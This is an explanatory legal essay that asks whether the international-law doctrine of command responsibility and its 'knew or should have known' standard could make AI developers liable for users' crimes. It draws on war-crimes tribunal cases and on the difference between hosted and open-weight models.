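# Could the "knew or should have known" standard of command responsibility apply to AI developers?

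## What command responsibility is, and why it is being compared with AI liability

Command responsibility, or superior responsibility, is the rule of international criminal law under which a superior can be punished for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The rule developed around armies, where a general who never ordered a massacre may still be criminally responsible for it if the general knew or should have known that troops were committing it and did not use the power of command to stop them or to punish them afterwards. Disputes about artificial intelligence now involve the same combination of power, warning and inaction, which is why people compare the rule with the liability of AI companies.

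Suppose a company's reviewers read a user's conversations with its chatbot and find the user describing violence against other people. The company does not tell the police, and the user later kills. The company neither wanted the killing nor took part in it, but it had a warning and some power to act. Families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the shootings at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia allege something close to this. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, a legal scholar's article in the Cobb County Courier, describes another suit alleging that Google flagged one user's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. The article raises two unsettled questions: whether a company that becomes aware of such signs must at least warn the authorities, and whether failing to intervene is negligence.

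### The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. He surrendered in September 1945 and appeared before an American military commission five weeks later. The prosecution listed 123 acts by his troops, including 59 added on the day the trial opened. The first item alleged a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, in which more than 25,000 civilians died. The prosecution charged Yamashita himself with failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" these atrocities. The commission heard 286 witnesses, convicted him on 7 December and sentenced him to hang.

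His lawyers went to the US Supreme Court, which turned them down on 4 February 1946. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, is narrower than its reputation. Chief Justice Harlan Stone considered only whether the law of war obliges a commander to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control troops, and whether a commander who neglects that duty may be personally responsible when crimes follow. He did not review the evidence. He answered yes, mainly because the law's purpose is to protect civilians and prisoners, and it would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could ignore the rules with impunity. Stone's footnotes also record an important limit from an American military order of 1901, which held that an officer could not be guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it.

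Frank Murphy, one of two dissenting justices, objected that nobody had alleged that Yamashita knew of the crimes. American forces had done all they could to wreck his communications and his hold over his army, and had then prosecuted him for losing that hold. Murphy said this amounted to charging a man with "the crime of inefficiency". According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), Murphy conceded that some element of knowledge, or a direct connection with the atrocities, would have made the problem entirely different.

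In his dissent, as the United Nations War Crimes Commission reports it, Wiley Rutledge said that the commission that convicted Yamashita had not expressly found that he knew of the crimes. Its findings mentioned the prosecution's evidence that crimes on such a scale must have had the general's wilful permission or secret orders, but it concluded only that there had been widespread atrocities and a failure of "effective control". Rutledge could not tell whether it had convicted Yamashita of knowingly allowing the crimes or of negligently failing to discover them, and he thought such ambiguity was unacceptable in a capital case. Yamashita was executed on 23 February, according to the Legal Tools database.

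Scholars disagree on how to read *Yamashita*. Meloni (2007), in *Command Responsibility*, takes the reasoning to be that Yamashita had joined in the crimes, through acquiescence or secret orders, but notes that other writers condemn the verdict as strict liability, or punishment without proof of fault. On either reading, the case supports a commander's duty to control troops but is poor authority for any particular test of knowledge, which treaty drafters had to supply later.

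### From the post-war trials to Article 28

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not address command responsibility. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them, was the first international instrument to codify the rule. The UN Security Council included a version in Article 7(3) of the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which it created in 1993 to try crimes from the wars there. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), then split the rule in two.

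| Provision | Who is covered | Knowledge | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Superiors generally | Knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach | All feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Article 7(3) | Superiors generally | Knew or "had reason to know" | Necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it |
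| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such | Knew or "should have known" | All necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, including civilians | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | The same, where the crimes concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |

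The last two rows matter a good deal for AI because the head of a technology company is a civilian. The words "should have known" come from the military paragraph, whose text is in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, so that standard would not apply to a technology executive before the ICC. A prosecutor would have to meet the harder test, which University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* sets out, and show that the executive either knew or consciously disregarded clear information.

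National law varies more. Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* counts at least 16 ICC member states that have adopted all or many of the requirements of Article 28(a), and at least 50 other states that have some provision for punishing commanders or superiors.

Definitions of command responsibility differ in wording but share three elements. First, the superior must have effective control over a subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. Second, the superior must have actual knowledge of the crimes or constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who did not know but should have. Third, the superior must have failed to take the reasonable steps available. The doctrine applies only when someone else has committed a crime. According to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a factsheet from the International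 Committee of the Red Cross, formal rank is not essential; real power over the subordinate is enough, and political leaders can have it as well as officers. Nor is this strict liability, according to the factsheet, since superiors have to take only the steps within their power.

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for an omission. A commander who orders a crime, or knowingly helps with it, is guilty under the ordinary rules on perpetrators and accomplices. Command responsibility covers cases outside those rules, and O'Sullivan (2022), in *New court, same division*, describes it as a fallback for when prosecutors cannot prove a more direct form of participation. An omission is punishable only if there was already a duty to act. Commanders have such a duty under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges them to prevent, suppress and report breaches. For an AI company, the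 duty would have to come from another source or be created.

### What the superior is guilty of

Lawyers have long disagreed about what crime such a superior is convicted of. Some see the superior as a kind of accomplice, guilty of the subordinates' murders. Others think the crime is a separate one, dereliction of duty, committed by failing to prevent or punish the murders.

The way a court characterises a commander's guilt can affect his sentence. Meloni describes the case of Naser Orić, a former commander of the armed forces in Srebrenica, for whom prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal requested 18 years. The trial chamber held him responsible "merely for his neglect of duty" and gave him two. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judges had mistaken the nature of his guilt, but the appeals chamber acquitted him altogether in 2008. Germany avoided part of this difficulty in its 2002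 code of international crimes by making failure to control subordinates and failure to report their crimes offences in their own right.

The ICC could have settled the nature of command responsibility in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, but it did not. In 2018 its appeals judges acquitted him, by three votes to two, of responsibility for murder, rape and pillage by his troops. They were so divided that they wrote separate opinions. The trial judges had treated command responsibility as a distinct form of liability. On appeal, Judge Eboe-Osuji called it a form of accomplice liability and pointed out that dereliction of duty is not among the crimes the court can try. O'Sullivan thinks the text of the Rome Statute favours holding commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, but would prefer a separate offence because it would punish commanders for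 their own fault.

The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected in 2001 that it seems wrong to class a superior with murderers and torturers for negligently failing to realise what subordinates were about to do. Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, replies that criminal law has never required an accomplice to share the killer's state of mind. A commander who does not care enough to monitor his troops may also show more contempt for civilians than one who monitors, learns of a risk and hopes for the best. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the military setting. Robinson justifies treating negligence so severely because the oversight of armed forces has repeatedly exposed civilians to horrific danger.

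Applying the rule to AI raises the same dispute. If the superior is an accomplice, the equivalent for AI is convicting an executive of a stranger's murders, and Robinson's defence would need evidence that supplying a general-purpose model is dangerous in something like the way commanding troops is. A separate offence of failing to act needs less support, so it looks like the better version to apply to AI.

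### Developers, deployers and users

The people between an AI model and a victim are more loosely connected than those in an army's chain of command. The developer is the company that trains a general-purpose model and releases or offers access to it. A deployer is a business or agency that builds the model into its own product or operations, as a bank might do for customer service. The user is whoever types the request. Downstream misuse is harmful use by a user or deployer whom the developer did not direct.

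A developer's ability to detect and stop misuse depends largely on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can inspect use and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement, so a developer that later learns of misuse cannot stop it by closing an account.

### Criminal and civil liability

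In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and normally has to prove a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, an injured person sues, usually for money, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* draws this distinction between American tort law, the civil law of injuries, and the law of armed conflict, which includes command responsibility. The fault required also varies within criminal and civil law. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) divides crimes into those that require knowledge, those that require only negligence, and strict liability offences, such as speeding, that require no mental element. In civil law, negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, while a strictly liable defendant has to pay however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in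 runaway AI* (2026) reports that which of these standards should govern AI companies is a core dispute over harm by AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

Civil and criminal law both use the phrase "should have known", which causes confusion. In civil negligence, an ordinary lapse can be enough. For a criminal conviction, Robinson argues, the departure from proper care must be gross, which excludes a moment's inattention by someone trying in good faith to do the job. A court might therefore find that a company should have known of a danger, and order it to pay, on facts that fall far short of what a criminal conviction requires.

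### Applying the rule and borrowing its structure

Whether command responsibility legally applies to AI developers is a separate question from whether its structure would be a good model for other law, and the answers may well differ.

Command responsibility has a narrow legal reach. The ICC tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and a shooting by one private user is ordinarily none of these. A customer also doesn't much resemble a subordinate. Scholars who have tried to extend the doctrine to AI have mostly focused on weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can itself count as a subordinate because, like a soldier, it operates inside an organised system of command and control. But the superior in their account is still a military commander. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation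 and Accountability*, doubts that the doctrine's elements can be met even for military systems, because it is hard to say that a commander who neither controls nor understands a system should have known what it would do.

In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks takes up Geoff Corn's idea of "procurement or acquisition accountability", which comes closest to covering developers. Under this proposal, the people who tested an AI weapon would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that it might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and could have limited that risk but did not. If the behaviour was not reasonably foreseeable, nobody would be criminally liable.

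Corn's idea already extends command responsibility to testers, who command no one. It also concerns what they should have known about a machine's tendencies, rather than about crimes by particular troops. In both cases, a person who has the power to prevent harm, and who knows about it or has the means to find out, does not act. A legislature could write that pattern into a statute for AI companies without treating their customers as soldiers. It would still have to specify how much power is enough and how far a company must go to find out about potential harm.

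Existing law offers several routes to a similar result. A victim can sue in negligence, if the developer owed them a duty of care, or in product liability, on the theory that the model's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues that tort law has an important but secondary role, and that administrative regulation would be better if one had to choose between them. A prosecutor might charge the company with aiding and abetting the user's crime, or with an offence of its own.

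Both criminal routes require a blameworthy human being. According to Just Security, an online law journal, a generative model's unpredictability arguably shields its developer wherever the law requires knowing or wilful conduct. American law holds a corporation responsible for what employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit, while English law bases this responsibility on the acts of senior managers. But Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that an AI model is neither an employee nor a manager, and that both systems need a person with a guilty mind. In the case of the unreported user, that person would have to be someone like the reviewer who read the messages or the manager who decided not to call the police.

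## Whether users are under a developer's control

Command responsibility would not cover a killing by the unreported user, even if the company had commanded that user like a soldier. According to the University of Nottingham, Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute is limited to "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court". An ordinary murder or fraud planned with a chatbot is not genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a war crime needs a link to an armed conflict.

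This limit decided part of one case. Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza was a Rwandan politician who helped run RTLM, a radio station that incited the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. In *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) accepted that he had controlled the station's staff before 6 April 1994, just before the massacres began. But they were not satisfied that any broadcast between 1 January and that date had directly incited genocide. They thought one broadcast had encouraged ethnic hatred and another was perhaps an implicit call to kill, but held that neither was enough. Without a proven crime by the staff while he controlled them, the judges could not uphold his conviction as their superior.

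Direct and public incitement to genocide is committed through words alone and is punishable whether or not anyone acts on it. A user with genocidal intent could therefore commit an international crime by having a model write and post public calls for genocide. A militia member could also commit one by using a model to choose civilian targets. It therefore matters whether a court would treat such users as the developer's subordinates.

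### Effective control and mere influence

The definition of effective control as a material ability to prevent or punish crimes comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2001 appeal judgment in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia. How the superior exercises that ability does not matter. The IRMCT's *Superior-subordinate relationship*, a collection of rulings kept by the body that took over from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, shows that formal authority is not enough by itself. A court may presume that someone with official powers has real control, but the defendant can show otherwise.

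In Čelebići, the prosecution relied on a looser test that required only substantial influence over the perpetrators. According to the IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, the judges rejected this test because they found too little support for it in state practice and court decisions, particularly as a rule that would impose criminal liability. Case Matrix Network describes the trial of Dario Kordić, a civilian politician who had tremendous influence in central Bosnia and sometimes gave orders to Bosnian Croat forces. The trial judges still found that he was not their superior, because he lacked the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.

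In the 2007 appeal of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander, however, the judges held that this ability counts only if it comes from an existing relationship, formal or informal, in which the accused is senior to the perpetrator. They gave the example of a police officer, who may be able to prevent and punish crimes throughout a district without being the superior of every criminal in it. The Čelebići judges had made a similar point about two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom could stop the other by physical strength or force of personality. They did not think the doctrine was meant to make the stronger guard criminally liable for the other's acts.

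Judges later applied the requirement of hierarchy strictly. In 2011, judges held that coordination between soldiers and civilian attackers did not make the civilians an officer's subordinates. In 2015, judges held that a Rwandan civilian official was not proven to be soldiers' superior just because they had obeyed his order to shoot at Tutsi.

This strictness is justified because the superior's position creates the duty to act. If the rule did not require such a position, it would make criminals of everyone who could have stopped an atrocity and did not.

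### How a factory director and a radio founder met the test

Civilians can have effective control too. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges explained that a civilian superior must have a degree of control similar to a military commander's, but need not exercise it in the same way. A company director, for example, cannot convene a court-martial but may have other ways to prevent or punish crimes.

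Alfred Musema ran the Gisovu Tea Factory, a state-run enterprise in Rwanda. According to Northeastern University's *Musema (ICTR-96-13)*, he stood trial for transporting armed attackers, including factory employees, ordering them to attack Tutsi, and taking part himself. The trial judges gave their verdict in January 2000. In *Factual Findings*, the part of the judgment on his authority, they relied mainly on his power to appoint and dismiss staff. He could have removed a worker who took part in the crimes, or threatened to. With the same powers, he could have tried to stop the use of the factory's vehicles and uniforms in attacks.

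Musema's influence extended well beyond the factory. Witnesses said that factories like his provided clinics and schools, and an expert testified that their wages allowed local people to pay the taxes that paid local officials. The judges accepted that the wider population, including independent plantation workers, saw him as powerful, but they were not satisfied that he controlled anyone except his employees. *Legal Findings* records that the judges declined to hold him responsible as a superior for one assault because prosecutors had not shown that any of the attackers worked for the factory or were otherwise his subordinates.

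The Musema case is a strong precedent for treating an employer as a superior, but a weak one for punishing an employer who only failed to supervise, because Musema went to the attacks with a rifle and led several of them. The judges inferred his knowledge from his presence and also held him directly responsible.

Ferdinand Nahimana, who played a leading part in founding RTLM, more closely resembles a technology executive. He was not officially the station's director, but the ICTR found that he controlled its staff because he sat on the committee that acted as its board, could sign for its bank accounts and chaired the committee that oversaw its programmes. The ICTR also relied on the fact that he acknowledged the journalists' mistakes at meetings with the Ministry of Information and promised to correct them.

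Perhaps the most telling evidence that Nahimana could restrain RTLM's staff when he wanted to came from the last weeks of the genocide. The station had been attacking the United Nations peacekeepers and their commander, General Dallaire, on air. The French ambassador told Nahimana that this had to stop, Nahimana promised to speak to the journalists, and the attacks stopped within about two days. The appeals judges upheld his conviction for failing to prevent or punish his staff's incitement to genocide.

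Nahimana argued that civilians could be superiors only if they had powers like those of public authorities, and only over people with whom they had a direct, individual relationship. The judges rejected both arguments and also held that he had to use his power even if he shared it with others.

His subordinates, though, were the station's journalists and other employees, not its listeners. This distinction mattered in the case of Barayagwiza, who also led an extremist party. The trial judges had noted that party members, unlike employees, are not bound by their jobs to follow the leadership. On appeal, the judges accepted that he had substantial influence over the party's militants and its allied militia, but found no proof that he could prevent or punish the crimes of all of them, so they overturned his conviction as superior for the militants' incitement.

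### Activities within a civilian's responsibility

For civilian superiors, Article 28(b)(ii) also requires that the crimes concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The Rwanda tribunal's statute had no such clause, but Musema's judges reached a similar result by finding that he had formal authority over employees only while they were on factory premises or on factory business.

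Applied to an AI company, the clause would exclude a programmer who commits a war crime while away on military service, but not one who commits a crime through the software the company pays him to write.

The standard is harder to apply to users. A prosecutor would always have to show first that the user was a subordinate. An executive could also say that a user's war is the user's own activity, and the prosecutor could reply that the relevant activity is the use of the company's service. That reply is fairly convincing when an automated cyberattack runs on the company's own computers, but much less so when a user asks for advice and then carries out a massacre elsewhere.

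### Executives and their employees

The ICC can try only individuals, so "the developer" in an ICC case would mean particular managers. These managers easily meet the control test for their employees, because they can dismiss or reassign them and withdraw their access to a model. That is at least as much power as Musema had over his factory workers.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, gives the example of a software engineer at a state intelligence agency who designs a social media algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against an ethnic minority, knowing that this will worsen the group's persecution. Mass riots and coordinated attacks follow. If the engineer worked for a private company instead, his managers would have effective control over him, and the crime would concern the work they paid him to do. If he committed an international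 crime this way, and they knew and did nothing, a prosecutor would have a plausible case against them.

This fits Coco's broader conclusion about superior responsibility. Coco doubts that an AI system can itself be a subordinate, but accepts that the people who use one can be. If human subordinates misuse AI to commit crimes, their superior may be liable under the ordinary conditions. Coco also stresses that preventing and punishing crimes are separate duties, so a manager who learns of a crime only afterwards still has to act.

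In a large company, several people could be superiors of the same employee. The tribunals repeatedly held that more than one person can have effective control, and that one person's power to prevent a crime does not excuse another who also had it. A prosecutor might therefore pursue both the engineer's immediate manager and the chief executive, provided each had effective control over the engineer.

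This does little to help most victims of downstream misuse, because the person who harms them is a customer. The company's reviewers may have mishandled a warning, but that alone is not an international crime for which their managers could be held responsible.

### Developers and users of hosted models

Hosting gives a developer more than the ability to inspect use and close accounts, as a comparison with open-weight models shows.

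| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what users do | Yes, if the company keeps and reviews records | No |
| Refusing requests | Yes, and the company can change what the model refuses | Only through training before release, which users may be able to undo |
| Ending access | Yes, by closing the account | No, once the user has a copy |
| Enforcing usage terms | By suspending the user or suing | By suing, if the company can identify the user |
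| Reporting crimes | Yes, with records of the user's activity | Only from what the company learns elsewhere |

There is a reasonable case that a developer that hosts its model has effective control over its users. The Čelebići definition covers a material ability to prevent crimes by any means. If a user is running a cyberattack through the model, closing the account may stop it at once, which is more than many commanders could do. As Coco notes, the ICC's definition also includes the ability to refer a matter to the competent authorities, which a company that holds a user's messages can do. The judges in Nahimana held that a superior's legal power may come from a contract, and usage terms are a contract that lets the company suspend users who break them.

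But these powers are limited. A banned user may open another account or move to a different company's model, and someone planning a shooting may not need a model at all. A refusal denies that person some help but doesn't stop them. The company's ability to prevent a crime therefore depends on how much the crime relies on its service.

Even a company that could certainly stop a user's crime would be in the same position as the police officer in Halilović's case, because it can intervene but the user is not its subordinate. Its terms of service let it withdraw a product from users who break certain rules, but they do not give it authority over users' conduct in general. The ability to report a crime cannot by itself make someone a superior either, since anyone who learns of a crime can usually call the police.

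The judges took into account Musema's power over the factory's vehicles, but they derived it from his authority over the workers. If he had instead rented trucks to strangers, he could have refused a suspicious customer or taken a truck back, and he might well have deserved blame for doing neither. But he would not have been the customer's commander. A developer that hosts a model is in much the same position as a truck rental firm.

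Coco draws the same distinction when considering whether AI systems can be subordinates, writing that control over a weapon or an algorithm "differs qualitatively" from control over individuals. The distinction applies equally to users. A developer that hosts its model has a great deal of power over the tool and, through it, some influence over the person using it, but influence does not amount to the control Čelebići requires.

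The relationship between a developer and an ordinary user fails the test mainly because there is no hierarchy between them. A legislature borrowing the rule's structure could drop the requirement of hierarchy and keep the requirement of a material ability to prevent harm. The law would then cover many developers that host their models, but it would also cover banks, phone companies and truck rental firms unless it specified who had the duty.

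Coco writes that if courts came to see superior responsibility under international law as a separate offence of failing to act, it could develop into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including crimes involving AI. Coco adds that this might require significant legal development and rethinking the doctrine's foundations.

### Military and police customers

Armed forces and police are the customers most likely to commit an international crime with a model, and some suppliers now set conditions on how these customers use their models. Bechrakis argues in *Code of War* that this gives private companies a growing role in deciding how states use force.

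Her main example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and designated the company a "supply chain risk", which excluded it from defence procurement. A federal judge blocked the designation on 26 March 2026. OpenAI had replaced its general ban on military uses with narrower restrictions in 2024, and it negotiated terms for classified defence work.

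Bechrakis infers that control over AI systems increasingly means control over how armies use force. Contract terms and built-in restrictions determine what a military can do with a model, and the model's output affects which targets officers consider and how quickly they decide. She reports that in operations against Iran, AI has cut the time between identifying a target and striking it from days to hours. If she is right, the supplier is more involved than a distant manufacturer whose role ends at delivery.

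Her argument shows that suppliers have influence, but not that they have effective control. Anthropic could withhold its product for certain purposes, but it could not order a unit to cease fire, remove an officer or start a court martial. When it insisted on its conditions, its customer tried to exclude it from defence contracts, and a rival agreed its own terms. Subordinates cannot normally dismiss their commander, and the dispute suggests that, if anything, the customer had more power over the supplier than the reverse.

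Bechrakis wants courts to interpret concepts such as control and foreseeability with a better understanding of how AI systems shape decisions, though she does not claim that suppliers command soldiers. Her approach seems reasonable for foreseeability, but applying it to control risks reviving the substantial influence test that the Čelebići judges rejected.

Several people can have effective control over the same subordinates, so a supplier could in principle have it alongside the army's own commanders. If a company's representative directed military operators day to day, and they regularly obeyed, a court might find an informal hierarchy. A company's own technicians would remain under its executives' control even while working alongside a military unit. But an ordinary supply contract, even one with strict conditions, doesn't create either situation.

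The same reasoning applies to police forces. In another of Coco's examples, an intelligence officer oversees the development of a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses the results to detain members of one group. Coco suggests the officer might be guilty of aiding and abetting persecution. A supplier who knew of such a plan could face a similar accusation, but the liability would be for helping the police and would not require proof that the supplier commanded them.

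### People who run open-weight models

A developer's relationship with someone running an open-weight model fails the test most clearly, because there is no hierarchy and the developer has little ability to intervene. The developer can publish a licence that forbids war crimes, but that is at best a formal power, which doesn't count under Čelebići if it gives no real control. Popović and others, a later appeal excerpted in the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, states that a superior who could not perform the functions needed to prevent or punish crimes had no material ability to do so.

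The developer had a material ability to prevent misuse before release, since it could have kept the weights private. However, the rulings require the superior to have power over the particular perpetrator at the time of the failure to act. In the case of Zlatko Aleksovski, a civilian prison warden, the judges said that a superior must already have the relevant powers before failing to use them. In another case, judges held that a commander cannot be charged with crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took charge. The developer has power over the weights only before release, when it has no relationship with the future user.

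If another company hosts the open-weight model, it gains most of the powers in the table's hosted column. It can inspect how people use the model and close their accounts, which the original developer usually cannot do. But the host would be no more the user's superior than a developer that hosts its own model.

Applying the effective control test to AI companies would create an awkward incentive. Yamashita's enemies worked to break his control over his army, but an AI company can give up control voluntarily by publishing its model's weights. It would then have a better defence than a competitor that kept its model on its own servers and watched for misuse. A statute modelled on command responsibility could avoid this by requiring the developer to justify the release itself, and by basing liability on what the developer knew, or should have known, while it could still decide against release.

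## What "should have known" requires

A legislature that wants to hold developers responsible for what they should have known must decide how much ignorance to excuse. Courts and treaty drafters have answered this question in several ways. The table lists six tests, starting with the hardest for a prosecutor or claimant to meet.

| Test | Wording or content | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | "Knew" | Every version of command responsibility, and many ordinary crimes |
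| Wilful blindness | Believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it | American law, as the Supreme Court defined it in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011) |
| Conscious disregard | "Consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | Civilian superiors under Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute |
| Reason to know | "Had reason to know" | Military and civilian superiors at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals |
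| Should have known | "Owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | Military commanders under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute |
| Ordinary negligence | What a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realised | Civil claims for carelessness |

The order is approximate because the tests differ in kind as well as strictness. Some depend on the defendant's state of mind, and others on what information had reached the defendant or how carefully they behaved.

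### Knowledge and deliberate ignorance

Prosecutors can prove actual knowledge without a confession or a signed memo. In their judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, excerpted by Case Matrix Network, the judges held that a court may infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence if it considers the particular superior's situation at the time.

Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. In the leading American case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, without American patent markings. It asked a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's. The claim against Pentalpha required knowledge of infringement, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict because a jury could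 find that the company had blinded itself to the patent.

For wilful blindness, the justices required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. They rejected a lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", and distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A manager who suspects that a particular user is planning an attack and tells staff not to open the file could meet both conditions, but one who never thought to check would meet neither.

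### Whether a commander must go looking

The most important dispute about constructive knowledge concerns a commander who has no alarming information because he never set up a way to get it. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. Trial judges at the ICTY (the Yugoslavia tribunal) convicted him on nineteen counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. They found that he had ordered the crimes and that, in any event, he had failed as a commander to prevent or punish them.

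In their March 2000 judgment, the trial judges interpreted "had reason to know" to include a duty to find out. As Robinson quotes them, a commander had reason to know of an offence if he "failed to exercise the means available to him to learn of the offence", should have known of it in the circumstances, and was criminally derelict in not knowing.

Prosecutors in the Čelebići case were arguing for much the same reading. They said a superior had reason to know either when he had information that put him on notice or when he lacked it through a serious dereliction of his duty to obtain it. In February 2001 the appeals judges of the ICTY accepted only the first possibility, holding that a superior was liable "only if information was available to him which would have put him on ...". Failing to set up a monitoring system might bring military discipline, but it would not necessarily be a crime.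 Three years later the appeals judges in Blaškić's case said that Čelebići had settled the question and that his trial judges' interpretation "must be corrected".

The Čelebići judges had two main reasons. First, the tribunal's statute punished superiors for failing to prevent or punish crimes, and did not make failing to learn of them a separate offence. Second, they reviewed the trials held after the Second World War and concluded that courts which spoke of a "duty to know" had been dealing with defendants who already had warnings. The industrialist Hermann Röchling, for example, was supposed to keep himself informed about the treatment of deported workers, but he had also inspected his plants and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms.

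Robinson thinks the judges misunderstood the prosecution. The judges argued against a duty to know about every crime, which would be strict liability, but the prosecutors had proposed only a duty to try to find out. A commander who tried and failed would not be liable. Liability also required that the commander could have obtained the information and that the neglect was serious. Robinson also disputes the judges' account of the history, citing William Parks's 1973 survey, which concluded that the post-war tribunals had "almost universally" adopted the "knew or should have known" standard.

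Robinson's best example is a commander who tells her staff never to report crimes by her own forces. They obey, she hears nothing, and she would be acquitted under the appeals judges' test. The Čelebići judgment contains a partial answer, since the judges said that a court could presume knowledge if a superior had the means to obtain it and "deliberately refrained from doing so". Robinson welcomes a similar line in the Blaškić appeal but finds it hard to reconcile with the requirement of information. Even taken at face value, this reasoning most clearly covers a commander who forbids reports. One who merely neglects to ask for them would have a better chance of acquittal.

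In other respects the tribunal's test is easier to meet than it sounds. The information can be quite general. The Čelebići judges gave the example of a commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read a report containing such information, as long as someone had provided it or made it available to him. Robinson objects that this is too harsh on a commander who had no reasonable chance to read the reports and would be acquitted under a negligence test.

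*"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (Fellmeth and Crawford, 2022) treats "reason to know" and "should have known" as equivalent. Under its definition, a commander has reason to know of a crime when ordinary supervision produces information that would alert a reasonable person. But this definition assumes that the supervision happened, and the two tests differ when it did not. In 2009, the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba held that "should have known" requires "more of an active duty" to find out what troops are doing, whether or not any information is available at the time. That puts the ICC's military standard much closer to the Blaškić trial judgment than to the appeals judgments. Whether AI companies have a comparable duty to find out is a separate question.

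### The harder test for executives

An AI executive is a civilian, so the ICC would apply the test of conscious disregard instead. The executive must have been aware of information that clearly indicated the crimes. An unread report could be enough at the Yugoslavia tribunal but not at the ICC, because nobody can consciously disregard a report they have never seen. A grossly inadequate reporting system would not be enough either, unless the executive had kept it that way to stay ignorant, and even then a prosecutor would have to explain what information the executive had disregarded. The executive could therefore escape liability on the same facts for which Robinson wants to convict a general.

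Other courts have been less lenient with civilians. The Rwanda tribunal applied "reason to know" to Ferdinand Nahimana, the radio founder. *Had reason to know standard*, another of IRMCT's collections of rulings, reports that the appeals judges rejected his argument that liability required direct personal knowledge of what his journalists were saying. They also thought it irrelevant that the Ministry of Information had not described the broadcasts as criminal. The Čelebići judges, however, left open whether customary international law sets the same requirements for military and civilian superiors.

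Robinson suggests that a sound argument may have persuaded the drafters of the Rome Statute to adopt its civilian test, though critics see the test as a concession that governments made to protect their own politicians. Armies train people for violence, weaken their inhibitions and place them under strict discipline, and commanders have explicit duties to supervise them. Most civilian superiors are in a different position, and he thinks it quite plausible that they should be liable only for what they were actually aware of. He doubts that his defence of "should have known" extends to civilians at all, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it against technology companies.

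How much the military standard would demand where AI is involved is also uncertain. Coco asks whether it would require a high degree of foresight and technical understanding, or only what is reasonable given that such systems can behave unpredictably. Coco thinks that lawmakers could make commanders liable for every failure of an AI system, but that reading existing law this way would be a stretch.

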